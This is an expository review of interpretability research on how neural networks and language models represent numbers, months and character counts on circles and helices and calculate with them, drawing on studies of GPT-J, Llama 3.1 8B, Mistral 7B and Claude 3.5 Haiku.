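Every term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. If the second number were always 6, the network could use one fixed rotation, which is a linear map. When both numbers vary, a weighted sum of features of $a$ and features of $b$ can't compute the result. Such a sum has the form $F(a,b)=g(a)+h(b)$, so $F(0,0)+F(6,6)$ must equal $F(0,6)+F(6,0)$. But on the clock, 0 + 0 and 6 + 6 both land on 0, where the cosine is 1, while 0 + 6 and 6 + 0 both land on 6, where it is −1. The left side would have to be 2 and the right side −2.

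A dictionary can only sum its atoms, so it can represent the two numbers before the addition and the answer after it, but a nonlinear part of the network has to perform the rotation that produces the answer.

### Small networks that learned remainders

Researchers first worked out this calculation in networks trained only to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of all pairs. It memorised those first and started to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

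A Fourier transform shows how strongly a series repeats at each frequency. At frequency $k$, consecutive numbers are $k/113$ of a turn apart. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had noticeable weight in the network's number vectors, and its later parts used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network's score for each candidate answer $c$ was close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

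This formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Each cosine reaches its maximum when $c$ is the correct answer, but one frequency alone would barely separate that answer from the next-highest-scoring one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to 112/113 of a turn. The same wrong answer scores only 0.28 when all five frequencies are averaged with equal weights.

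The products were also visible at frequency 14, where one of the MLP directions that the output layer uses carried about $44.6\cos\alpha\cos\beta-43.6\sin\alpha\sin\beta$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the angles of the two inputs. The two weights are nearly equal in size, so this is approximately a multiple of the first addition formula.

Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the prediction loss, while deleting everything except those five cut it by 70%. Keeping only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, halved the loss. Deleting those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give. The evidence that this one small network adds by rotating is very strong.

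### Two calculations on the same circle

The same circle can support another method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and compared two designs. The first had ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. It used the addition formulas, a method the researchers call the Clock. Attention can supply the products in those formulas because it multiplies a vector from one token by a weight that depends on another. The second design had constant attention weights, so it couldn't multiply this way and learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

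The Pizza starts by averaging the two points:

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{E}_a$ is the point for $a$ and $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. On the clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, lies at 30 degrees, on the other side of the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum lie on one such line, and the network only has to find out which line it is. The regions closest to each line look like pairs of pizza slices. Because a point and its mirror image mean the same thing, an absolute value can replace the multiplication, and two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value.

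The resulting score for an answer $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

whereas the Clock's score has only the second factor. The extra factor gives the Pizza a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other and average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. (With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause trouble.) The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. Reduced to one circle, it answered 32.8% of the problems correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%.

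When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. But plotting the number vectors showed circles in both networks, so finding a circle isn't enough to tell how a network calculates with it. Other networks in the study arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and some ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

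The two methods are more alike when described abstractly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. The periodic approach also appears outside transformers that handle symbols. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator trained on pictures of numbers combines periodic features using the same trigonometric identities.

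### The number helix in language models

A language model doesn't need to learn remainders modulo 113 to do ordinary addition, where only the digits wrap around, the last one with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models of six to eight billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

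In GPT-J, the activations for successive numbers repeated strongly with periods 2, 5 and 10, and also had a part that grew steadily with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because it was prominent and partly because people count in tens, and proposed that the activation for a number $a$ is a linear function of

$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]\quad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100.$$

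With a single period, this is an ordinary helix, like a spring. With four periods, it is a "generalized helix", in which four circles share one axis. One of the formula's nine components, the sine for period 2, is zero at every whole number.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation on that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how far the score of the correct answer rose. They compared this with inserting the real activation for the right number, or only the part of it along nine principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

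| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation and outperforms the principal components. This is a demanding comparison because principal components can take whatever shape fits the data best. A polynomial with as many terms scored only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so the formula can't fit arbitrary data. Deleting the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. The helix does worse than the principal components on the division, multiplication and equation tasks, so the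 models probably store something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Judged by the effect on the answer, the nine-part helix for $a+b$ described the last token's activation better at some layers than 27 principal components did. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with combinations of the periodic functions preserved roughly three quarters of their performance.

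They conclude that all three models use the Clock, but this goes further than their evidence because they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into a third. They suspect this step uses the addition formulas, but the Pizza algorithm would also start and end with circles. They acknowledge this gap, and also that the helix for $a+b$ has less influence in Llama than in the other two models. The method would have to change for models such as Gemma 2 9B, which represents each digit as a separate token and so must also combine the digits.

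The model already has a linear part that grows with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that it also uses circles because they make it more accurate, much as written digits are more accurate than a slide rule. In a preliminary test, GPT-J's linear part was too noisy to add well on its own.

### Where the periods come from

Repetition with periods 2, 5 and 10 is nearly universal. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at these periods in the Fourier transforms of number representations from many language models and from older word vectors such as GloVe. They found the same peaks in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. Round numbers are presumably more common than their neighbours, which is enough to give the counts a period of 10.

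A Fourier peak doesn't guarantee a usable circle. If a network stored each two-digit number as the sum of its digits, a Fourier transform would show a peak at period 10, because the last digit contributes to every value. But 3, 12, 21 and 30 would all be stored as the same value, so no probe could recover their last digits. Fu and colleagues prove that, in general, a linear probe can read the remainder modulo $T$ better than chance only if there is Fourier power at period $T$ or its harmonics, but no amount of such power guarantees that one can.

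They trained networks of about 300 million parameters on identical text and probed for the last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored at chance. When every number in the training text was drawn at random with the right overall frequencies, the transformer kept its peaks but its probe score fell to chance. Exchanging number sequences between passages, which broke the link between numbers and the words around them, lowered the score to 28.8, and limiting the context to two tokens lowered it to 40.6. Models therefore seem to learn usable circles from several sources, including the words around a number and the other numbers nearby.

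Training on arithmetic can also produce codes for remainders, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. With tokens of up to three digits, adding nine-digit numbers makes each output token a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry. Networks trained on this task developed nearly perfect codes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. With sums small enough to fit in one token, nothing wraps around, and the probes stayed near chance. The number base also matters. Training in base 15 produced clean codes for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, while base 16, which is not a product of smaller coprime numbers, produced none.

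A shared peak may come directly from the text, so the agreement between models is weaker evidence for rotation than it looks. Kantamneni and Tegmark's case therefore depends on their interventions. Usable circles also seem to help. The transformer trained on normal text learned long addition much faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers, though the second had also lost other knowledge about numbers. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B had cleaner circles for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, while most other short periods changed little.

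### How a dictionary describes 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, approached addition from the other side. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activate which others on a given prompt. For "36+59=", the graph has two main routes:

- A rough route, in which a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to one for a sum near 92.
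- An exact route, in which features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to one for that pair of endings, and then to one for sums that end in 5.

Together, the routes give 95, the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the rough route settles the tens. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. People explain addition that way in the model's training text, but the method does not appear in the graph.

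Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for a pair of endings a lookup table feature. The one for 6 and 9 also fires outside arithmetic problems. In an academic citation, it fires where adding the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, should give the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. In an astronomical table, the 6 and 9 feature fires where an observation that started at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. By the researchers' own estimate, the method that produced these examples gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

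A transcoder needs such intermediate features for the same reason that a rotation needs products. Suppose a single feature detected "the sum ends in 5" from a weighted sum of the two endings. The weighted sum would have to be positive for 6 + 9 and 2 + 3, but not for 6 + 3 or 2 + 9. This is impossible, because the weighted sums for the first two pairs add up to the same total as those for the last two. A feature that detects one particular pair avoids the problem, and later features can add up the outputs of these pair features.

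### Do the two descriptions conflict?

The memorised table described by Lindsey and colleagues and the rotation described by Kantamneni and Tegmark look different but share much of their content. Periods 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit. The straight part of the helix and the period of 100 give only the approximate size, since neighbouring numbers on a circle of 100 are 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse. If the four periods count equally, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 1.12 out of 4, while one that is wrong by 10 scores 3.81. Both descriptions therefore predict that wrong answers will often be off by exactly ten.

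The geometric description needs fewer parts than a full table of features. For last digits, it takes two coordinates for each number, four products and two coordinates for the answer. The table needs ten features for the last digit of each number, 55 for the possible pairs (if order doesn't matter) and ten for the last digit of the sum. However, only a few of those features are active on any one prompt, and each has a label that a person can check. The rotation is a single rule for all the pairs, but a person can see it only by knowing which directions to look along.

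If the model adds with a lookup table, deleting the feature for 6 and 9 should spoil only the sums with those endings, whereas if it adds by rotation, deleting the circle of period 10 should affect all sums. A table can also contain one wrong entry among many correct ones, which a clean rotation can't. The citation experiment doesn't help to choose between the two accounts, because changing a 6 to a 9 moves the answer's last digit from 5 to 8 both in a table and by turning three more steps on a circle of ten.

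The network could use a lookup table to perform the rotation. If exactly one pair feature is active, a weighted sum of pair features can write the cosine and sine of the answer's angle directly, with one stored value per pair. Lookup features might then supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. But the network might instead combine the angles of the two last digits by multiplication. Together, those angles specify a point on the surface of a doughnut, and a transcoder, whose training favours many narrow features, might still cover that surface with one feature per pair. The lookup features alone therefore don't show that the network memorised a table.

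In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced much of Llama 3.1 8B's addition to 28 neurons in one MLP, grouped in clusters that each compute the sum for one period. Twenty-eight neurons are too few for a lookup table with one neuron for each of the 55 pairs. Llama's MLPs also multiply two functions of their input, so they could form the products in the addition formulas directly.

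Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for the same mechanism in three transcoders for that layer. They selected the features that write mainly into the 16-dimensional subspace that the 28 neurons write to, which gave 50, 48 and 87 features. These covered the same periods as the neurons, and their atoms had an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 with individual neurons' output directions. Some of this overlap follows from how they chose the features, but that choice doesn't explain the effect of removing them on the model's answers. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered addition accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%, and removing the 87 features lowered it to 30.6%.

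For this layer, then, the dictionary and the circles describe largely the same mechanism, and the dictionary uses about two to three times as many parts as the network does. The role of 24 of the 87 features is unclear. The other 63 closely resemble neurons, and removing only those left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that they are artefacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups lowered accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may act as a backup. The search for these features was also easier because Feucht and colleagues had already found the subspace by intervening on the model. Without it, a researcher would have had to pick the 87 features out of a dictionary of 131,072.

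## Days and months: is the circle used for the calculation?

To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and only later convert 14 into February. It does not seem to rotate the month circle by half a turn or look up a memorised answer. The model uses the month circle, but it adds on other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

### Finding circles among the atoms

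In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for circles inside trained SAEs by grouping atoms by cosine similarity. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many atoms, and neighbouring atoms point in similar directions, so a whole circle should end up in one group. For each group, they ran the SAE on many activations, kept only what that group's atoms contributed, and plotted the result along its principal components.

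In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 features into 1,000 groups and looked through roughly half of them. Three groups, for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, showed circles in the right order. In Mistral 7B, an open model from Mistral AI, they looked through about 2,000 groups and found weekdays and months again, but nothing else so clear. They don't know why they found so few. Most such features may need more than two dimensions, the grouping may be too crude, or there may not be many to find. The method would also miss the four-atom circle, because its atoms are all at least 90 degrees apart.

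The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than a circle. This fits Olah's description of a curved feature as a family of rays.

### Testing whether a feature needs a plane

Two unrelated features that happened to share a group would also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if, after some shift and rotation, it splits into simpler parts. The parts must either be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never occur together, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction. A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible.

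Real data never fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers scored each candidate plane in two ways:

- The separability index measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other, at whichever rotation of the plane makes this smallest. Independent parts score zero. A circle scores high, because one coordinate always narrows the other down to two values.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin straight band. A large share suggests that many of the points belong to a feature with fewer dimensions.

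When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by a combination of these scores, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. With another way of combining them, months came 105th. The scores can shorten a search, but a person still has to recognise the circle.

The two scores also don't distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate points. No straight line passes through more than two corners of a regular heptagon, and one coordinate of a corner almost determines the other, so seven isolated weekdays would do well on both.

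### Changing the starting day

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has both circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

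They then intervened on the token that names the starting day or month. They fitted a linear probe that maps the five leading principal components to a point on a circle, moved that point to where a different day belongs, and set everything else in the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, setting these two coordinates changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the other day. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle, the answers suggested that the angle determines which day the model uses.

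The plane they found by grouping SAE atoms also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, intervening with the fitted probe left the old answer's score 2.58 below the new one's on average, and intervening in the SAE's plane left it 2.01 below. The SAE's plane transferred better to other layers. At layer 6, intervening with the probe fitted on layer 8 left the old and new answers practically tied on average, while intervening in the SAE's plane still left the old answer 2.32 below the new one. This dictionary therefore kept the circle in a usable form, though finding it required grouping the atoms.

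These interventions show that the model takes the starting day from the circle, but not that it reaches the answer by rotating the circle, because a lookup table would also need the starting day. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, Engels and colleagues saw no circle for the answer in the leading principal components. A clear one appeared at layer 25 of Mistral after they subtracted everything that the starting day and the offset could explain separately. They suggest that the model may use the Clock or the Pizza to produce this circle, but they did not test this.

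### Six plus August is fourteen

Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" For offsets of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

The model's mistakes are already evidence against rotation. On a circle, adding four months is the same rotation from November as from January. But when Feucht and colleagues allowed offsets of up to two cycles, the model scored 95–100% on questions that stayed within the year, week or day, and only 55–65% on those that ran past the end. Some of this gap may come from the larger numbers in the second group, and the wording of the prompt also matters. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee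 (2026) measured 95% accuracy when they gave the same model the month prompts from Engels and colleagues and took the highest-scoring month as its answer.

Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions in small subspaces of the last token's activation to find where the calculation happens. They trained separate subspaces to represent the starting month, the offset and the answer.

Just before the MLP in layer 18 (of 32), these exchanges succeeded 93–99% of the time for the starting value and the offset, across all three cyclic tasks. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while exchanging the answer now succeeded 85–98% of the time. The layer 18 MLP therefore combines the two inputs. Ordinary sums such as "6+8=" showed a similar pattern, but their two inputs were harder to separate, and exchanging them succeeded just over 60% of the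 time.

If the model got its answer by turning the month circle, that circle should be visible at the last token around layer 18. Probes easily detected the circle at the token that names the starting month. At the last token, they did not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the probes searched only the five leading principal components. Engels and colleagues had already found that such a search can miss an answer circle unless other information is subtracted first. The case against rotation depends more on the results of moving activations between month problems and plain sums.

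### Patching between sums and months

Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that holds the answer to "6+8=" and inserted it into a month question at layer 18. The model then tended to answer February. Such insertions produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each cyclic task, and for months they did so about as often as the model answers unaltered questions correctly.

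The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. When they moved the part of the activation that carried the answer to "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model answered 14. It never became more likely to name a month. Questions whose answer was March led to different numbers when their sums were 3 and 15. If the model had already reduced the sum to a position on a circle of twelve, those two activations would have held the same answer.

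This also explains many of the mistakes. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer is June. On month questions that the model got wrong, moving the activation into a plain sum revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In these cases, the model had added correctly but then converted the sum to the wrong month.

The insertion that made the model output 14 also raised the probability of 114, and sometimes made 114 the most likely output. Feucht and colleagues suggest that working with months does not require the model to represent hundreds. The circles would produce the same confusion. Because 100 is a multiple of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the numbers 14 and 114 sit at the same angle on every circle with one of these periods.

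### Twenty-eight neurons

A neuron in Llama's MLP computes two linear functions of its input, passes one of them through a smooth relative of the ReLU, multiplies the two and adds a multiple of a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by how much of this output vector lay in the subspace that holds the sum. A score of 1 means it lies there entirely, and a random vector would score about 0.06. They set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons, or about 0.2% of the MLP. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

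Each of the 28 responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the plane that holds the circle of the same period. None has a period of 12, the period of the month circle.

For "four hours after 18:00", the model has to add 18 and 4. On each circle, this means adding two angles:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
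| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° |

Neurons with the same period produce each of these angles together. Each neuron contributes its output vector, scaled by how active it is, and the sum of these vectors points close to the correct angle. These four circles don't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42, which differ from it by 20, but the circle of period 50 does.

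Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, which supplies the products that the addition formulas require. On the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one sum mainly for the starting value and the other mainly for the offset. For example, in one period-5 neuron, one sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the offset is 1, 6 or 11. Only six neurons have period 5, and there are 25 possible pairs of remainders, so these neurons cannot form a lookup table with one neuron per pair, even though this neuron looks like a single entry when viewed alone.

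Feucht and colleagues then switched neurons off, either the 28 or all the others in the same MLP. (The unaltered scores differ a little from those above because they come from a separate run.)

| Task | Unaltered | Only the 28 left in this MLP | Without the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

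The 28 neurons thus account for most of this MLP's contribution to all four tasks. The drop in addition accuracy from 95% to 86% comes mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold may have left out some neurons with long periods. Without the 28, accuracy is still well above chance, especially for hours, so other parts of the model must be able to do some of the computation.

Even the period-2 circle, which records only whether the sum is odd or even, affects the model's output. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just its two neurons, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. Neighbouring months are close together on the larger circles but opposite each other on this one.

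### Which circles did the work

Llama 3.1 8B takes the starting month from a circle of months in calendar order, but it doesn't add by turning that circle. The calculation is still geometric, but the sum is represented on other circles, whose periods suit decimal numbers. The month circle is easy to plot, and a researcher who looked only at it would probably have guessed that the model adds by turning it. The other circles are hard to see without intervening on the model or already knowing from work on arithmetic which periods to try.

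A list of sparse dictionary features that showed "six" and "August" early on and "February" later would leave out the intermediate sum, 14. But the transcoder features that Shabalin and Piotrowski matched to these neurons cover the same base-ten periods, so they would probably be active on month questions too. A feature for sums ending in 4 would be a better clue to the method than a picture of the month circle.

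The model must also turn August into 8. The two coordinates of the month circle each rise and fall once every twelve months, so no weighted sum of them repeats every five or ten. Yet in the models that Engels and colleagues tested, these coordinates were enough to specify the starting month. If Llama 3.1 8B works the same way, its layers before the addition must convert the position on the circle into a number nonlinearly.

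After the addition, a circle of months appears again, this time for the answer. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged Llama's layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a closed curve through the averages. Moving the activation along this curve from one day to another shifted the model's probability through the days in between, while moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. The late circle therefore affects the answer, but only after the addition. A forum post, *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026), reports a weekday loop at a similar depth in Gemma 2 2B and in the features of a cross-layer transcoder, but includes no interventions.

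So one month circle comes before the calculation and the other comes after it. Haim and McNamee found a matching split in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing the starting month at its own token affected the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the last token affected it mainly in the last third.

### How far the result goes

Feucht and colleagues analysed one model, so Mistral or a much larger system might calculate with months differently. They asked the model only to count forwards, not to find the month four months before July or the number of months from July to September. They also leave open how the model turns 14 into February, the step where many of its mistakes arise.

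Their steering experiment was the most direct test of the base-ten circles. They trained probes on plain sums only, then used those directions in month, weekday and hour questions to set the angles to a sum they chose. On average, the model's answers followed the chosen sum. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and results varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire's companion article, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The other interventions don't need this enlargement, so the evidence for the shared addition step is stronger than the evidence that these circles alone control the answer.

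Weekdays fit least well. When Feucht and colleagues moved activations from weekday questions into plain sums, the numbers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5. But steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They admit this is messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days. The ablations still show that the model needs the same neurons for weekdays.

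### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also asked whether the positions between neighbouring days on the circle mean anything. They found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it a little towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this reading. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which make the model predict an hour. Moving the activation halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large move in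 a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

They also moved the activation around the circle at an even speed in layer 2 and watched the later layers. The later layers changed little near each weekday and a lot in between, so the response went up in steps. The same movement at layer 28 had a smoother effect. This suggests that the smooth transitions Wurgaft and colleagues observed came partly from intervening so close to the output.

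Uncertainty about the day didn't put activations in the gaps between days either. When a prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation stayed in line with one of them and moved 21–27% closer to the centre. An ordinary feature for that day can represent this by activating more weakly.

If the gaps between the days are empty, a dictionary with one atom per weekday loses nothing there, though its labels still leave out the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be an especially favourable case for this view, because there are only seven and each has its own token. Months may be different, since the word "winter" falls between December and January on the month circle that Engels and colleagues recovered from Mistral's SAE.

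## Counting characters to break a line

A language model has to track the number of characters in the current line when it continues text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, court rulings and source code. Unlike a weekday, this number has no token of its own, and it can take 150 or more values. Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks it, in what is probably the most complete account so far of a commercial language model calculating with a curve.

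### Will "aluminum" fit?

In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the last one stops at 42, just before the name of a chemical element. If the next word is "tin", it fits. If it is "aluminum", the space, the word and the full stop need ten characters, and only eight are left, so the model should predict a newline.

A model receives only a list of token numbers, so it can't see when a line is full as a person can. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of a word it has not yet written. The researchers tested this by rewrapping prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

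An attribution graph shows the outline of the method. Features for the position in the current line and features for the width of the previous line together activate features for the distance to the limit. The distance features combine with a feature for saying "aluminum" to activate one that predicts a newline. Every step therefore has a feature, but the graph doesn't show how the model uses the position and width to compute the distance.

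### Ten features for 150 counts

In a crosscoder with 10 million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that respond smoothly to the character count. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. For most counts, two are active. The ranges get wider as the count rises, much as people and animals distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular location.

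They also averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lie along a curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and has more complicated twists in the other three. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the atoms, which makes this a clear example of tiling.

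In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening. This is also evidence against the worry that a large dictionary will use more and more atoms on a common curve. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the pattern, which would explain why the tiling is more stable than on a circle, which has no starting point.

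They did find another kind of splitting. Three features fire at roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fires for lines of any width, one mainly for long lines, and one mainly when the limit is near. These features divide up combinations of count and width, so the reassuring result applies only to the count curve.

### Why the curve ripples

Neighbouring counts have similar vectors. As two counts get further apart, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", after the oscillations that a sharp edge leaves in a filtered signal.

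Ringing results from fitting many values into few dimensions. Ideally, each count's vector would resemble those of its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others, so that the model never confused 42 with 90. This would be easy with 150 dimensions, but with fewer, the best approximation keeps only the lowest-frequency waves in the pattern of similarities.

The arithmetic is simplest if the counts form a closed ring. The best version in five dimensions then consists of a constant and two circles, one that goes round once over the whole range and one that goes round twice. If all five dimensions have equal weight, two counts at an angle $\theta$ from each other on the ring have a similarity of

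$$\frac{1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta}{5}.$$

This starts at 1 and reaches zero at 72 degrees. It falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, returns to zero at 144, and rises to 0.2 on the far side of the ring.

Real character counts have a beginning and an end, and the ranges widen, so they don't fit this picture exactly. But when the researchers described the real curve with such waves, they lost at most 10% of the variance compared with the same number of principal components, the best possible choice. The ripples also arise outside counting. The researchers produced them in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. In three dimensions the result looks like the seam of a baseball, a shape that earlier work had found for colours, dates and years.

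Unlike a generic wiggly curve, a curve made of circles can also be slid along itself by a single linear map. To move every count forward by five characters, the map turns the slow circle by the angle for five characters and the faster one by twice that angle.

### Lining up the count with the width

The model stores the width of a line at the newline token that ends it, on a second curve. Attention then compares this width with the count at the current token. An attention head multiplies the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at the current token by a query matrix $W_Q$, and the activation $\mathbf{y}$ at an earlier token by a key matrix $W_K$. The score

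$$(W_Q\mathbf{x})\cdot(W_K\mathbf{y})$$

determines how strongly the head reads from the earlier token.

Suppose that the count $i$ and the width $k$ each lie on a single circle, with an angle of $\omega$ per character, and that the head's matrices turn the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters. The score is then

$$\cos\omega(i+\varepsilon)\cos\omega k+\sin\omega(i+\varepsilon)\sin\omega k=\cos\omega(k-i-\varepsilon).$$

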